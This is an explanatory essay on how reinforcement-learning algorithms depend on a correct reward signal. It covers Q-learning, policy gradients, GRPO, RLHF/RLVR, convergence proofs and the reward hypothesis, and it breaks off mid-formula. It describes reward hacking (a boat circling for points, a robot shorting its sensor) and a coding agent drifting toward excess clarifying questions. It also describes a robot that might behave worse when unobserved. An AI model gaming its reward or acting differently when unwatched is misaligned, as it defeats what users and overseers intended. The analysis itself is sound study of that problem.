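# What reinforcement learning assumes about its reward signal, and where the assumption fails in deployment

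## How a reward signal trains an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical scores, called rewards, instead of from worked examples of correct behaviour. After the program acts and receives a reward, a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that actions that preceded high rewards happen more often. Engineers have used the method to train backgammon and Go players, steer stratospheric balloons, match drivers with passengers and turn language models into assistants that write code. Standard algorithms are designed on the assumption that the reward arrives and measures the right thing. That assumption is reasonable for a board game, where the rules determine who won, but much less safe in a home or a software product.

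### Agent, policy and return

In a robot that cleans a flat, the decision-making program is the agent, and the flat, the dirt and the people who live there are the environment. At each step the agent is in some state (which room, how dirty the floor, how much charge remains) and picks an action, such as moving to the next room, vacuuming or returning to the dock. It then receives a reward. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, written $\pi$. For each state, the policy may give a single action or a probability for each possible action. In most current systems it is a neural network with adjustable numbers called parameters, written $\theta$.

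The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s, a)$. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the model also assumes the agent sees the whole state, which a robot looking at one room does not. An MDP also simplifies the reward by having the environment supply it along with the next state, so nobody has to measure anything or pay anyone to judge.

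Rewards may come long after the actions that earned them. The agent's goal is therefore the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Murphy calculates that with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the shorter route is worth slightly more. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, and a robot trained that way would have no reason to cross a clean hall to reach a dirty kitchen.

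### Learning values, learning policies

Most algorithms use the reward in one of two ways. Value methods estimate how good each action is and then pick the best. Q-learning, the best known of them, keeps a number $Q(s,a)$ for the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. After every step it corrects that number:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

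Here $r$ is the reward just received and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales each correction. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a new one. The new estimate combines the reward with the best estimate available in the next state.

Suppose the robot's estimates all start at zero, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. It vacuums a dirty kitchen, receives a reward of 1, and the cleaning round ends. The estimate for vacuuming there rises to 0.1. On the next round, the robot enters the kitchen from the hall. That move earns no reward, but its estimate rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 because vacuuming the kitchen now has a positive estimate. Under suitable conditions on the reward and on exploration, repetition brings the two estimates to 1 and 0.9. Reward spreads backwards from the step that earned it to the steps that led there, and a mistaken reward would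 spread the same way. The robot usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one so that it also tries the alternatives.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly. The basic version, REINFORCE, runs a whole episode, works out the return $G_k$ that followed each action $a_k$, and applies

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_k \gamma^{k-1}\,\big(G_k - b(s_k)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

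The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make the chosen action more probable. The bracket sets how far to move them, and whether in that direction or the opposite one. Subtracting its second term, the baseline $b$, can remove much of the noise from the update. This does not change the update's average direction, because the probabilities of all actions in a state sum to one. The baseline is usually $V(s)$, the average return the current policy earns from state $s$, and the difference $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is called the advantage of the action.

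If the robot usually collects a reward of 0.6 when it starts in the hall, a round that collects 0.9 has an estimated advantage of +0.3, so its actions become more likely. A round that collects 0.2 has an estimated advantage of −0.4, so its actions become less likely even though the reward was positive.

### Comparing answers in a group

For a language model the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. The reward typically arrives once, after the last token. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network that engineers train alongside the model and that is often about as large. That is expensive, and it is hard to train such a network to be accurate at every token when only the last one carries a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative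 Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the group supplies the baseline:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they spread. Every token of answer $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$. The DeepSeekMath training run drew 64 answers per question. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses four, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

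| Rewards of the four answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | – |

GRPO strongly reinforces an answer that is the only success in its group and strongly discourages one that is the only failure. When all four answers score the same, the model learns nothing from the question, and a small constant in the denominator prevents a division by zero. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact numbers depend on details such as the size of the group and the convention for the standard deviation. For example, dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four changes the first row's advantages to +1.50 and −0.50. GRPO also limits how much one update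 can gain from changing a token's probability, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

An answer's advantage depends on what its neighbours received. One wrong score therefore changes the update for the whole group.

### Where the number comes from

None of these formulas specifies where $r$ comes from. In a game or a simulator, a programmer writes code that can read the complete state and compute the reward. A physical robot has to rely on sensors, and Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues observe in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) that "cleanliness" is hard to quantify from sensor data. A person could watch the agent and score it, but training takes far more scores than people can comfortably give.

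Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses a limited number of human judgements to score many more answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, or rate them. Engineers train a reward model, a network that predicts those judgements, and then train the language model to score well with the reward model. They usually subtract a penalty when the language model drifts from its starting point, because a model that optimises a learned score too hard ends up exploiting the score's mistakes. The reward model can also become less accurate as the language model improves and writes answers unlike those the reward model learned from. *DeepSeekMath* therefore tested a variant that keeps retraining the reward model on fresh answers, with 10% older data mixed in.

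Some tasks allow a direct check. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, to training that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function, the verifier:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if answer } y \text{ to prompt } x \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

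They set $\alpha$ to 10 and used roughly 30,000 prompts. For mathematics, the verifier extracted the final answer and compared it with the answer key. For instruction following, it checked whether the text met a stated constraint. Their 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the school-maths benchmark GSM8K rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. Their 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%, probably because it had little room to improve. Adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's output made the results noisier, so they left the scores out. Other RLVR systems use a suite of software tests or a second language model as the verifier.

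Product logs are the easiest source of rewards to collect, since users generate them anyway. An advertising system can count a click as a reward. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code editor modified to log whether programmers accept its suggestions. The editor records an acceptance if the programmer presses Tab, and a rejection if ten seconds pass without a press or the programmer makes some other edit. It doesn't ask for the programmer's opinion, so it records the same rejection whether the programmer disliked the code or spent the ten seconds answering the phone.

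### True reward and observed reward

Any of these sources can produce a reward that differs from what its designers wanted. The true reward is the score an action deserves by the designers' or users' own standards, whether or not anyone records it. The observed reward is the number the learning algorithm receives, which may differ from the true reward or be missing.

Everitt and colleagues turned this into mathematics by adding a corruption function $C$ to the MDP. With a dot for true reward and a hat for observed,

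$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big)$$

In an ordinary state, $C$ changes nothing. In their example of a state where it does, a house robot stands in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In the cleaning example, if the sensor reads 1 at every step and $\gamma$ is 0.9, staying in the shower forever has an observed return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while vacuuming the kitchen is worth 1. Q-learning, working correctly, therefore sends the robot to the shower, where the true return is zero.

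The shower example is invented, but the same thing happened in a boat-racing game that Everitt and colleagues also discuss. The trained agent circled in a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets for points while it lost every race. Reward hacking is behaviour like this, which earns high observed reward without the result the reward was meant to measure. Most algorithms work despite ordinary noise in the reward, because errors in both directions average out. The boat's errors didn't average out, because its score was too high every time it circled and the policy controlled how often it circled. A chart of training progress would have looked excellent, since such charts plot observed reward.

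RLVR has the same gap between the reward the designer intends and the reward the verifier emits. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, distinguishes the two and notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including errors. The survey also points out that someone has to choose the true reward, which applies well beyond mathematics. A correct answer reached by faulty reasoning deserves full marks if the designer cares only about final answers, but rewarding it is a mistake if the designer wants sound reasoning.

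### Two senses of deployment

How much a faulty reward matters after release depends on whether the system is still learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, use "train-then-fix" for the common arrangement in which developers train a policy, freeze it and deploy it. TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program, did not learn during its matches, and the policies that controlled balloons and fusion reactors also stayed fixed. A frozen policy maps states to actions without using the reward $r$.

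A faulty reward has already shaped an agent's behavior by the time it is deployed. If training taught the robot to stand in the shower, it will do so in every home that has one, and complaints will change nothing until somebody retrains it. But because the policy is fixed, testers can study it before release, and it will not acquire new ways to exploit the reward, although its performance may decline as the world changes. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes language models as static artifacts that gain nothing from the tasks they meet in use. It adds that real interactions rarely supply a numerical reward and instead return text, such as an error message.

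Other systems keep learning from live feedback. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its Tab completion model on users' responses to its suggestions, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version and collect the data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These results are good evidence that the feedback loop works, but weaker evidence that programmers ended up with better code, because the training rewarded something very close to acceptance.

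In this arrangement, a faulty reward keeps affecting training. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a case in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Composer, the same company's coding agent, can get a new version every five hours. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it didn't write, so training pushed it towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is sometimes right, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often. Editing rates would have fallen steeply if the team had not noticed the trend and changed the reward function. They noticed it because they monitored how often the model edited, separately from the reward.

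Jackson and colleagues still think live training has an advantage here. In a simulator, a cheating model just gets a higher score, whereas real users who need their work done will notice the cheating. Their argument assumes, as they acknowledge, that the reward "truly captures what users want", so that raising it improves the model. It also depends on users recognizing when something has gone wrong, and a programmer might not recognize a problem when the model asks one more polite question.

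Behdin and colleagues go further and argue that any system that still receives a reward after release, in a world too complex to master beforehand, should never stop learning. One of their examples is the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose matching system learned from live outcomes and brought in over $30 million of extra revenue a year. Some object that a fixed policy is safer because developers can test it thoroughly, and they reply that fixed policies degrade too. That is a fair reply about a changing world, but it does not address the problem of a bad signal, which a system that keeps learning will follow further than a fixed one can. They limit their claim to deployments where the signal exists and can be trusted, and they list click-through rates and suggestion acceptance among the reliable kinds. A server records these every time, but they may not track what users want. For the cleaning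 robot, even the recording is in doubt. A factory can fit enough instruments to score a robot vacuum in every situation, but they concede that feedback in a home is "sporadic at best".

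## What the algorithms require of the reward

Q-learning and REINFORCE require four things of the reward. First, it has to arrive for every action, because every update uses a reward and neither algorithm has a rule for a missing one. A robot vacuum whose owner comments on its work twice a week lacks most of these rewards. Second, the reward has to be right on average, although any single reading may be off. Third, its meaning has to stay fixed, so that a 1 earned today stands for the same result as a 1 earned next month, however much the policy has changed in between. Fourth, it has to be one number, on a scale that makes it sensible to add up rewards for different aims or from different people.

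These conditions appear in the proofs that the update rules work, not in the rules themselves. Sometimes they are stated as formal assumptions, and sometimes only in a definition or an aside.

### The conditions for Q-learning

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave the first full proof that Q-learning arrives at the right values. In their description of a learning step, the agent "receives an immediate payoff" after every action. The payoff may be random, but its mean depends only on the state and the action. They prove that every estimate $Q(s,a)$ then converges, with probability 1, to the optimal return it is meant to estimate, provided that:

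- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often;
- the rewards are bounded, so that none is larger in size than some fixed number;
- the learning rates $\eta_1, \eta_2, \dots$ used on successive tries of an action in a state satisfy

$$\sum_i \eta_i = \infty, \qquad \sum_i \eta_i^2 < \infty$$

The infinite sum of the learning rates lets the estimate move as far as it needs to from a bad starting value, and the finite sum of their squares makes later corrections small enough for the noise to die out. A rate of $1/i$ on the $i$-th try meets both conditions, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to about 1.64. In a task that ends after one action, this rate makes the estimate the plain average of the rewards so far.

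Watkins and Dayan use an imaginary card game in their proof. Each learning step is recorded on a card showing the state, the action, the next state and the reward, and the cards are stacked with the newest on top. The player starts in some state, chooses an action and searches down the stack for a card that matches both. The player then flips a coin weighted by that step's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the reward, moves to the next state and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and keeps searching. Watkins and Dayan show that the optimal values of this game are exactly the current Q-learning estimates. As the stack grows, the game's average rewards and transitions approach those of the real world because, in their words, the "raw data are unbiased". A card with no reward would be unplayable. If all the cards for one action had inflated rewards,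 the game would approach a world in which that action really did earn higher rewards.

Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, rebuilt this argument for students and relied on a single outside result, the Robbins–Monro theorem. It concerns an estimate $X_t$ that moves a fraction $\beta_t$ of the way towards each new observation $\xi_t$:

$$X_{t+1} = (1-\beta_t)\,X_t + \beta_t\,\xi_t, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\xi_t] = \Xi \ \text{ for all } t$$

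If the observations are bounded and the fractions satisfy the two sums, $X_t$ converges to $\Xi$. This result includes three of the four requirements: an observation has to arrive at every update, its mean has to be the quantity the engineer wants, and that mean has to stay constant, since it has no subscript $t$.

Later proofs loosened the conditions on the size of the rewards. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) requires only that their variance be bounded. This allows Gaussian noise, which is unbounded and which *Convergence of Q-value in case of Gaussian rewards* (2020) treats separately. But Jaakkola and colleagues still assume that the observed cost is an unbiased estimate of its mean. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) presents a convergence proof as code that a computer can check. *Reinforcement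 Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models* (2026) still gives essentially the same conditions as in 1992.

*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) points out that the learning-rate sums grow only when the agent visits the state and takes the action. If the agent cannot reach a state, the sum is empty, and no choice of learning rates makes it infinite. The same is true of an action whose reward never arrives, however often the agent takes it, because there is no update without $r$. The action's estimate stays at its initial value. If an engineer fills in the missing reward with a zero, the estimate changes again but moves towards a wrong value. The proof still holds when some rewards are missing, because it needs infinitely many rewards for each action, not every one. Gaps that occur by chance therefore only slow the learning, but gaps that depend on the reward itself do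 more damage.

All these guarantees apply to estimates stored in a table with one entry per state and action. Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations. Nearly all current systems use neural networks instead of tables, so good rewards do not guarantee success in practice. The proofs show what the algorithm needs from the reward even under ideal conditions.

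### The condition for policy gradients

Williams (1992) introduced REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. In his setting, every unit of a neural network receives the same reward, a single number $r$, after the network acts, and the aim is to raise its expected value. He proved that when all parameters share one learning rate, the average update is proportional to the gradient of expected reward, which points in the direction of fastest increase.

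The proof is short enough to show for a single decision. Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability of action $a$, let $\hat{R}(a)$ be its average observed reward, and let $b$ be the baseline. Since $\nabla \log \pi(a) = \nabla\pi(a)/\pi(a)$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\big] = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\big(\hat{R}(a)-b\big)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(a)}{\pi(a)} = \sum_a \hat{R}(a)\,\nabla\pi(a)$$

The baseline drops out because the changes in the probabilities sum to zero. What remains is the gradient of expected *observed* reward. To compare it with the gradient the designer wants, write $\hat{R}(a) = R(a) + e(a)$, where $R(a)$ is the true reward and $e(a)$ the average error:

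$$\sum_a \hat{R}(a)\,\nabla\pi(a) = \sum_a R(a)\,\nabla\pi(a) + \sum_a e(a)\,\nabla\pi(a)$$

The update is unbiased for the true reward when the last sum is zero. That happens if the average error is zero or the same for every action, since a constant average error cancels as the baseline did. A rater who adds half a point to every answer therefore does not bias the update, but one who adds it only to long answers pushes the policy towards length.

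A constant bonus at every step is not always harmless in tasks with many steps. The bonus accumulates, so an agent that can influence the length of an episode earns more reward by prolonging it.

Lecture notes for Stanford CS229, a machine-learning course, point out that the transition probabilities also cancel out of the gradient. The algorithm therefore works without any model of how the world responds to actions, but the reward remains in the gradient.

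GRPO departs slightly from Williams's requirement that the baseline not depend on the action being scored, because its baseline is the group's average reward, which includes the reward of the answer being scored. Subtracting this average shrinks the expected update to 3/4 of its size in a group of four and 63/64 in a group of 64, but doesn't change its direction. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes how much each question counts. Neither step removes a reward error that favours some answers in the group over others.

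### Noise and bias

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions with true rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and each reward reading carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single reading of each action says little about which is better, because the noise is five times the gap between them. But the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. After 10,000 trials of each action, the standard error of each average is $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so a gap of 0.2 is easy to detect.

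Now add a constant error of +0.3 to the second action. Its readings average 1.1, and it looks better than the first.

| Trials of each action | Standard error of each average | Chance the worse action looks better, noise only | The same chance with a constant error of +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 44% | 53% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 8% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | practically 0% | practically 100% |

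More data averages out noise in the reward, but if the reward is biased, it also makes the agent more certain of the wrong answer. After one trial of each action, the biased agent still ranks the actions correctly almost half the time, by luck. After 10,000 trials, it ranks them incorrectly and loses 0.2 of true reward on every choice, and further training on the same signal doesn't correct this.

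A policy-gradient learner fails in the same way. If it sets the probability $p$ of the first action through a logistic function of one parameter, the gradient is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in reward between the two actions. At $p = 0.5$ that is +0.05 with the true rewards and −0.025 with the observed ones, so the average update goes in the wrong direction. A larger batch reduces the noise in the update but does not correct its direction.

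Reward errors can change the ranking of two actions only if they differ between the actions by more than the gap in true average reward. An error of +0.1 on the second action would raise its average to 0.9, still below the first action's. An error of +0.3 on both actions would also preserve their order. Bias is therefore most dangerous when it differs between actions of nearly equal quality, which are the actions a well-trained policy mostly compares.

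### When the meaning moves

Williams writes that he "tacitly" assumes that the reward for a given input and output comes from a stationary distribution, meaning one that doesn't change with time. Otherwise the expected reward of a set of parameters would depend on the date and on what had happened before, and there would be no fixed quantity to maximise. A reward can still vary with circumstances if the state includes them. For example, a game that doubles all points in its final minute satisfies the assumption if the agent can see the clock.

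In the two-action example, now without the constant error, suppose the agent has tried the first action 10,000 times, with an average reward of 1.0, when that action's reward drops to 0.5. An agent that keeps a plain average will need about 6,700 more trials before the average falls below the second action's 0.8 and it switches. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, it would switch after about five, ignoring noise. This is one reason to use constant rates even though they violate the finite-sum condition. However, the estimates then never settle. If the reward noise has a standard deviation of 1, each estimate varies with a standard deviation of about 0.23, which is more than the original gap of 0.2 between the actions. With that gap, the worse action has the higher estimate about 27% of the time.

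A faster learning rate helps when the world drifts for its own reasons. It doesn't solve the problem when the reward depends on the policy. People's rewards appear to do just that: Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, cite a finding by MacGlashan and colleagues that human-provided rewards tend to depend on the learner's whole policy and not only on its current state. Imagine an owner who praises the robot for vacuuming the kitchen while that is a novelty and stops once it has become routine. The estimate for a perfectly good action sinks, though nothing about the floor has changed. In the mathematics, the average reward becomes $R_\theta(a)$, a function of the policy's own parameters, and the gradient acquires another term:

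$$\nabla J = \sum_a R_\theta(a)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(a) + \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,\nabla R_\theta(a)$$

REINFORCE estimates only the first sum. The second measures how the scores themselves change when the policy changes, and the algorithm treats it as zero.

### Rewards that are sparse, random or late

Some rewards look deficient and still meet every requirement. Random rewards are the easiest case, since the theorems concern averages.

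Sparse rewards, which are zero at almost every step, make learning hard for a different reason. Suppose an agent must choose correctly between two turns at each of 20 junctions to reach a reward. If it turns at random, it will succeed about once in a million runs. The zeros it receives on the failed runs are accurate, because it has achieved nothing yet. Murphy therefore treats sparse reward as an exploration problem that arises even when the reward function is correct.

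The usual remedy, extra rewards for promising intermediate steps, can create the very fault that the sparse reward didn't have. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it over and over. There is a safe form of bonus. The designer gives each state a score $\Phi(s)$ for how promising it is and adds

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

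to the reward of each step. When the agent adds up the discounted bonuses, every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the score of the starting state remains (provided the final state scores zero). The agent cannot change where it started, so the bonus doesn't alter which policy is best. Stepping up to the ball and back again gains nothing.

Delayed rewards don't break the assumption either. Q-learning, which Royal Holloway's history of the algorithm traces to a thesis called "Learning from Delayed Rewards", is designed to pass value back from late rewards to early actions. Williams gives a version of REINFORCE for episodes with a single reward at the end. But the reward does have to arrive eventually, and the system has to connect it with the actions that earned it. If a shop closes its log after a day and the customer returns the shoes after a week,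 the algorithm never receives that reward.

### Why the field adopted the assumption

In backgammon or Go, the program that moves the pieces also correctly determines who has won at the end of every game. The rules stay the same as the player improves, and the outcome is a single number. If the goal is to win, the reward therefore meets all four requirements automatically.

The reward is also quick to compute. A simulator can run the 20,000 trials in the last row of the table in almost no time, while a person who needed ten seconds to judge each one would take more than 55 hours.

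The assumption also made the mathematics possible. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), building on the MDP let researchers use established results, such as the existence of an optimal policy that is fixed and deterministic, and dynamic programming as a way to find it. Watkins and Dayan note that most reinforcement learning methods had lacked a guarantee like theirs. Benchmarks relied on the same assumption. When a deep version of Q-learning played 49 Atari games about as well as a professional games tester, other laboratories could run the same games and compare scores without first agreeing on what good play was.

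Developing algorithms on benchmarks that compute their own reward was a reasonable way to build a science. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan credit the reward hypothesis, the idea that reward can express any goal, with leading to many of the field's best-known algorithms and applications. But these benchmarks don't show how an algorithm behaves when the reward is missing. A score can also be computed exactly and still be the wrong one. In the boat race that Everitt and colleagues discuss, the game correctly counted the points for hitting targets, but the boat lost the race.

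### Can one number express any goal?

Researchers have defended the requirement that reward be a single number more explicitly than the other requirements. Richard Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis holds that having a goal amounts to maximising the expected total of one number that the agent receives. Silver, Singh and colleagues went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), proposing that intelligence, including abilities such as perception and learning, can be understood as serving to maximise reward.

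Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when Sutton's claim is true. They represent a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. One of their examples is a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Its designer's preferences have to satisfy five axioms:

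- Completeness: the designer can rank any two outcomes or call them equally good.
- Transitivity: the ranking has no cycles.
- Independence: if one plan is better than another, it stays better when the same coin toss might replace either with the same third plan.
- Continuity: given a best, a middling and a worst outcome, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middling one.
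- Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: an opening step $t$ scales the difference between any two continuations by the same factor $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1.

The first four are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They are enough for a numerical reward to exist, but that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and computing it could require a complete memory. The added axiom removes the dependence. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five if and only if there is a reward $r(t)$ for each step such that the value $u$ of step $t$ followed by history $h$ is

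$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

and the designer prefers whatever has the higher expected $u$. They have formalised the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

The axioms look mild, but ordinary instructions violate them. Tell the taxi to make as many trips as it can while using no more than 10 kilowatt-hours an hour on average. Plan A makes 2 trips on 8 kilowatt-hours. Plan B makes 4 trips on 14, which is over the limit, so A is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides each hour whether the taxi follows its plan or stays parked. A then averages 1 trip on 4 kilowatt-hours, while B averages 2 trips on 7 and is within the limit, so B is better. Mixing both plans with the same alternative has reversed the preference, contrary to independence. Bowling and colleagues show that limits of this kind can break continuity as well. So can an absolute priority: a designer who accepts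 no chance of a crash, however small, for the sake of punctuality has no gamble to offer as the equal of a late arrival. (A defender might reply that anyone who lets the taxi leave the garage has already accepted some chance of a crash.)

Risk aversion can also cause problems. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its designer scores it by the average total minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the total. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. A policy that depends only on the present state cannot do this. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their fifth axiom and fix it by including the earlier reward in the state.

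Skalse and Abate prove in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* that no standard reward can express certain tasks that involve several objectives, aversion to risk, or conditions on what the agent could do rather than what it does. The two papers essentially agree on the mathematics but differ on whether a goal that breaks an axiom is still legitimate. Someone who thinks the axioms define a coherent purpose will say that the hypothesis survives and that the instruction to the taxi needed rethinking. That answer doesn't help an operator who has to keep average energy use under a legal limit. Completeness is the axiom most open to doubt when a reward has to cover values that people consider incomparable.

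The theorem also doesn't determine the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward in a task doesn't change which policy is best, so a person's preferences don't fix the unit in which their reward is measured. Adding two people's rewards requires a conversion rate between their units, which somebody has to choose.

### Tasks that no reward can express

In their 2021 paper on expressivity, Abel and colleagues consider a designer, Alice, who knows which policies she would accept from a learner, Bob, and looks for a reward that makes exactly those policies the best ones. The reward has to be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current step and not on the history. Sometimes no such reward exists. For example, if Alice wants Bob to pick any compass direction on a grid and stick to it, four policies are acceptable, but no Markov reward makes all four better than every other policy.

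A two-room example shows why. A robot can mop or vacuum each room, and its owner wants it to mop exactly one, no matter which. If both acceptable policies are optimal, mopping must be as good as vacuuming in each room, because one policy mops it and the other vacuums it. Mopping both rooms and mopping neither are then optimal too, because the reward scores each room separately, while the owner's wish is about the combination. Giving the robot a memory of whether it has already mopped solves the problem. Bowling and colleagues report later work by Abel's group that does this in general by constructing a richer state.

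Another counterexample involves two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can distinguish between them, but Bowling and colleagues reasonably deny that this is a gap, because both produce the same behaviour.

These failures also occur outside puzzles. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each condition they tested, typically in small worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also showed that a method based on linear programming can find a suitable reward for any such task in any finite world, or establish that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. However, even if a task can be expressed in each of several environments separately, there may be no single reward that expresses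 it in all of them, which can be a problem for a company that sells one robot into many homes.

### Whose error is it?

Reward is by definition the number the agent receives, and the agent's only objective is to maximise it. If the number is wrong, the mistake is the designer's, not the algorithm's. Murphy's textbook fits this view, since it leaves the definition of the reward to the user. So does the story of Alice and Bob, in which Alice has to translate her task into a reward before Bob starts learning.

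Much of the answer is right. In the example with the constant error, the agent correctly learned that the second action yields an observed reward of 1.1. Watkins and Dayan's theorem applies to whatever rewards the agent receives, so a stable bias changes what the estimates converge to but not the guarantee that they converge. The error should therefore be fixed in the sensor, the rating form or the reward code, because a stronger optimiser would only reach the wrong policy sooner.

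The algorithm's guarantee assumes that a numerical reward arrives and that its average depends only on the state and the action. The definition gives no value for a missing reward, which is different from a low one. When the scores shift with the policy, the estimates have no fixed observed reward to converge to, so the guarantee fails even for the observed reward. Where no Markov reward can express the task, the designer cannot fairly be blamed for failing to write one, but can be asked to give the agent a better memory.

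Assigning the blame correctly also doesn't help the designer write a better reward. Abel and colleagues cite a remark by Michael Littman and co-authors that it is hard to decide how large a penalty to give for a scuffed wall or a clean fork dropped on the floor. The company that deploys a system may not even have written its reward. Its engineers can see in the log that an action's reward averages 1.1, with a standard error of 0.01, and find nothing suspicious. They have to find out some other way that the action deserves 0.8.

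## When the agent cannot see the reward

Q-learning and REINFORCE need rewards, but a robot vacuum may receive none for most of the day. While its owner is out, nobody scores how well it cleans the kitchen. In the mildest version of this problem, the agent receives a blank in place of each missing reward, and any score it does receive is correct. The blank marks the score as missing, whereas a learner gets no such marker when someone deletes records before training.

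*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen et al., 2024) describes a household robot that gets its scores from its owner and from sensors around the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, the owner may come home to a wet floor and give it a low score, which an engineer could treat as a delayed reward. But if the water dries first, the low score never comes. A robot that learns only from the scores it receives could end up spilling water freely when alone, or keeping away from the owner to avoid low scores. To prevent this, the paper models the reward for an action separately from the reward the agent observes.

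### The monitored MDP

A monitored MDP joins two processes. The environment is an ordinary MDP, with states, actions and rewards that carry the superscript $E$. The monitor is a second process with states, actions and rewards of its own, which carry the superscript $M$. Its state might be the room the owner is in, or the charge left in a sensor. One step runs as follows:

1. The agent sees both states, $s^E$ and $s^M$, and chooses a joint action $(a^E, a^M)$, such as vacuuming the kitchen and calling the owner to look.
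2. The environment moves to a new state and generates the environment reward $r^E$, the true reward of the work. It depends only on $s^E$ and $a^E$, so it is the same whether or not anyone is watching.
3. The monitor moves to a new state, which can depend on both states and both actions, and generates a monitor reward $r^M$. This is often a cost, such as the owner's annoyance at the call.
4. The agent receives $r^M$ and an observed reward $\hat r^E$, which is either a number or the blank, written $\bot$:

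$$\hat r^E_t \sim \mathcal{M}(r^E_t, s^M_t, a^M_t), \qquad \hat r^E_t \in \mathbb{R} \cup \{\bot\}$$

The agent's goal is to maximise the expected value of

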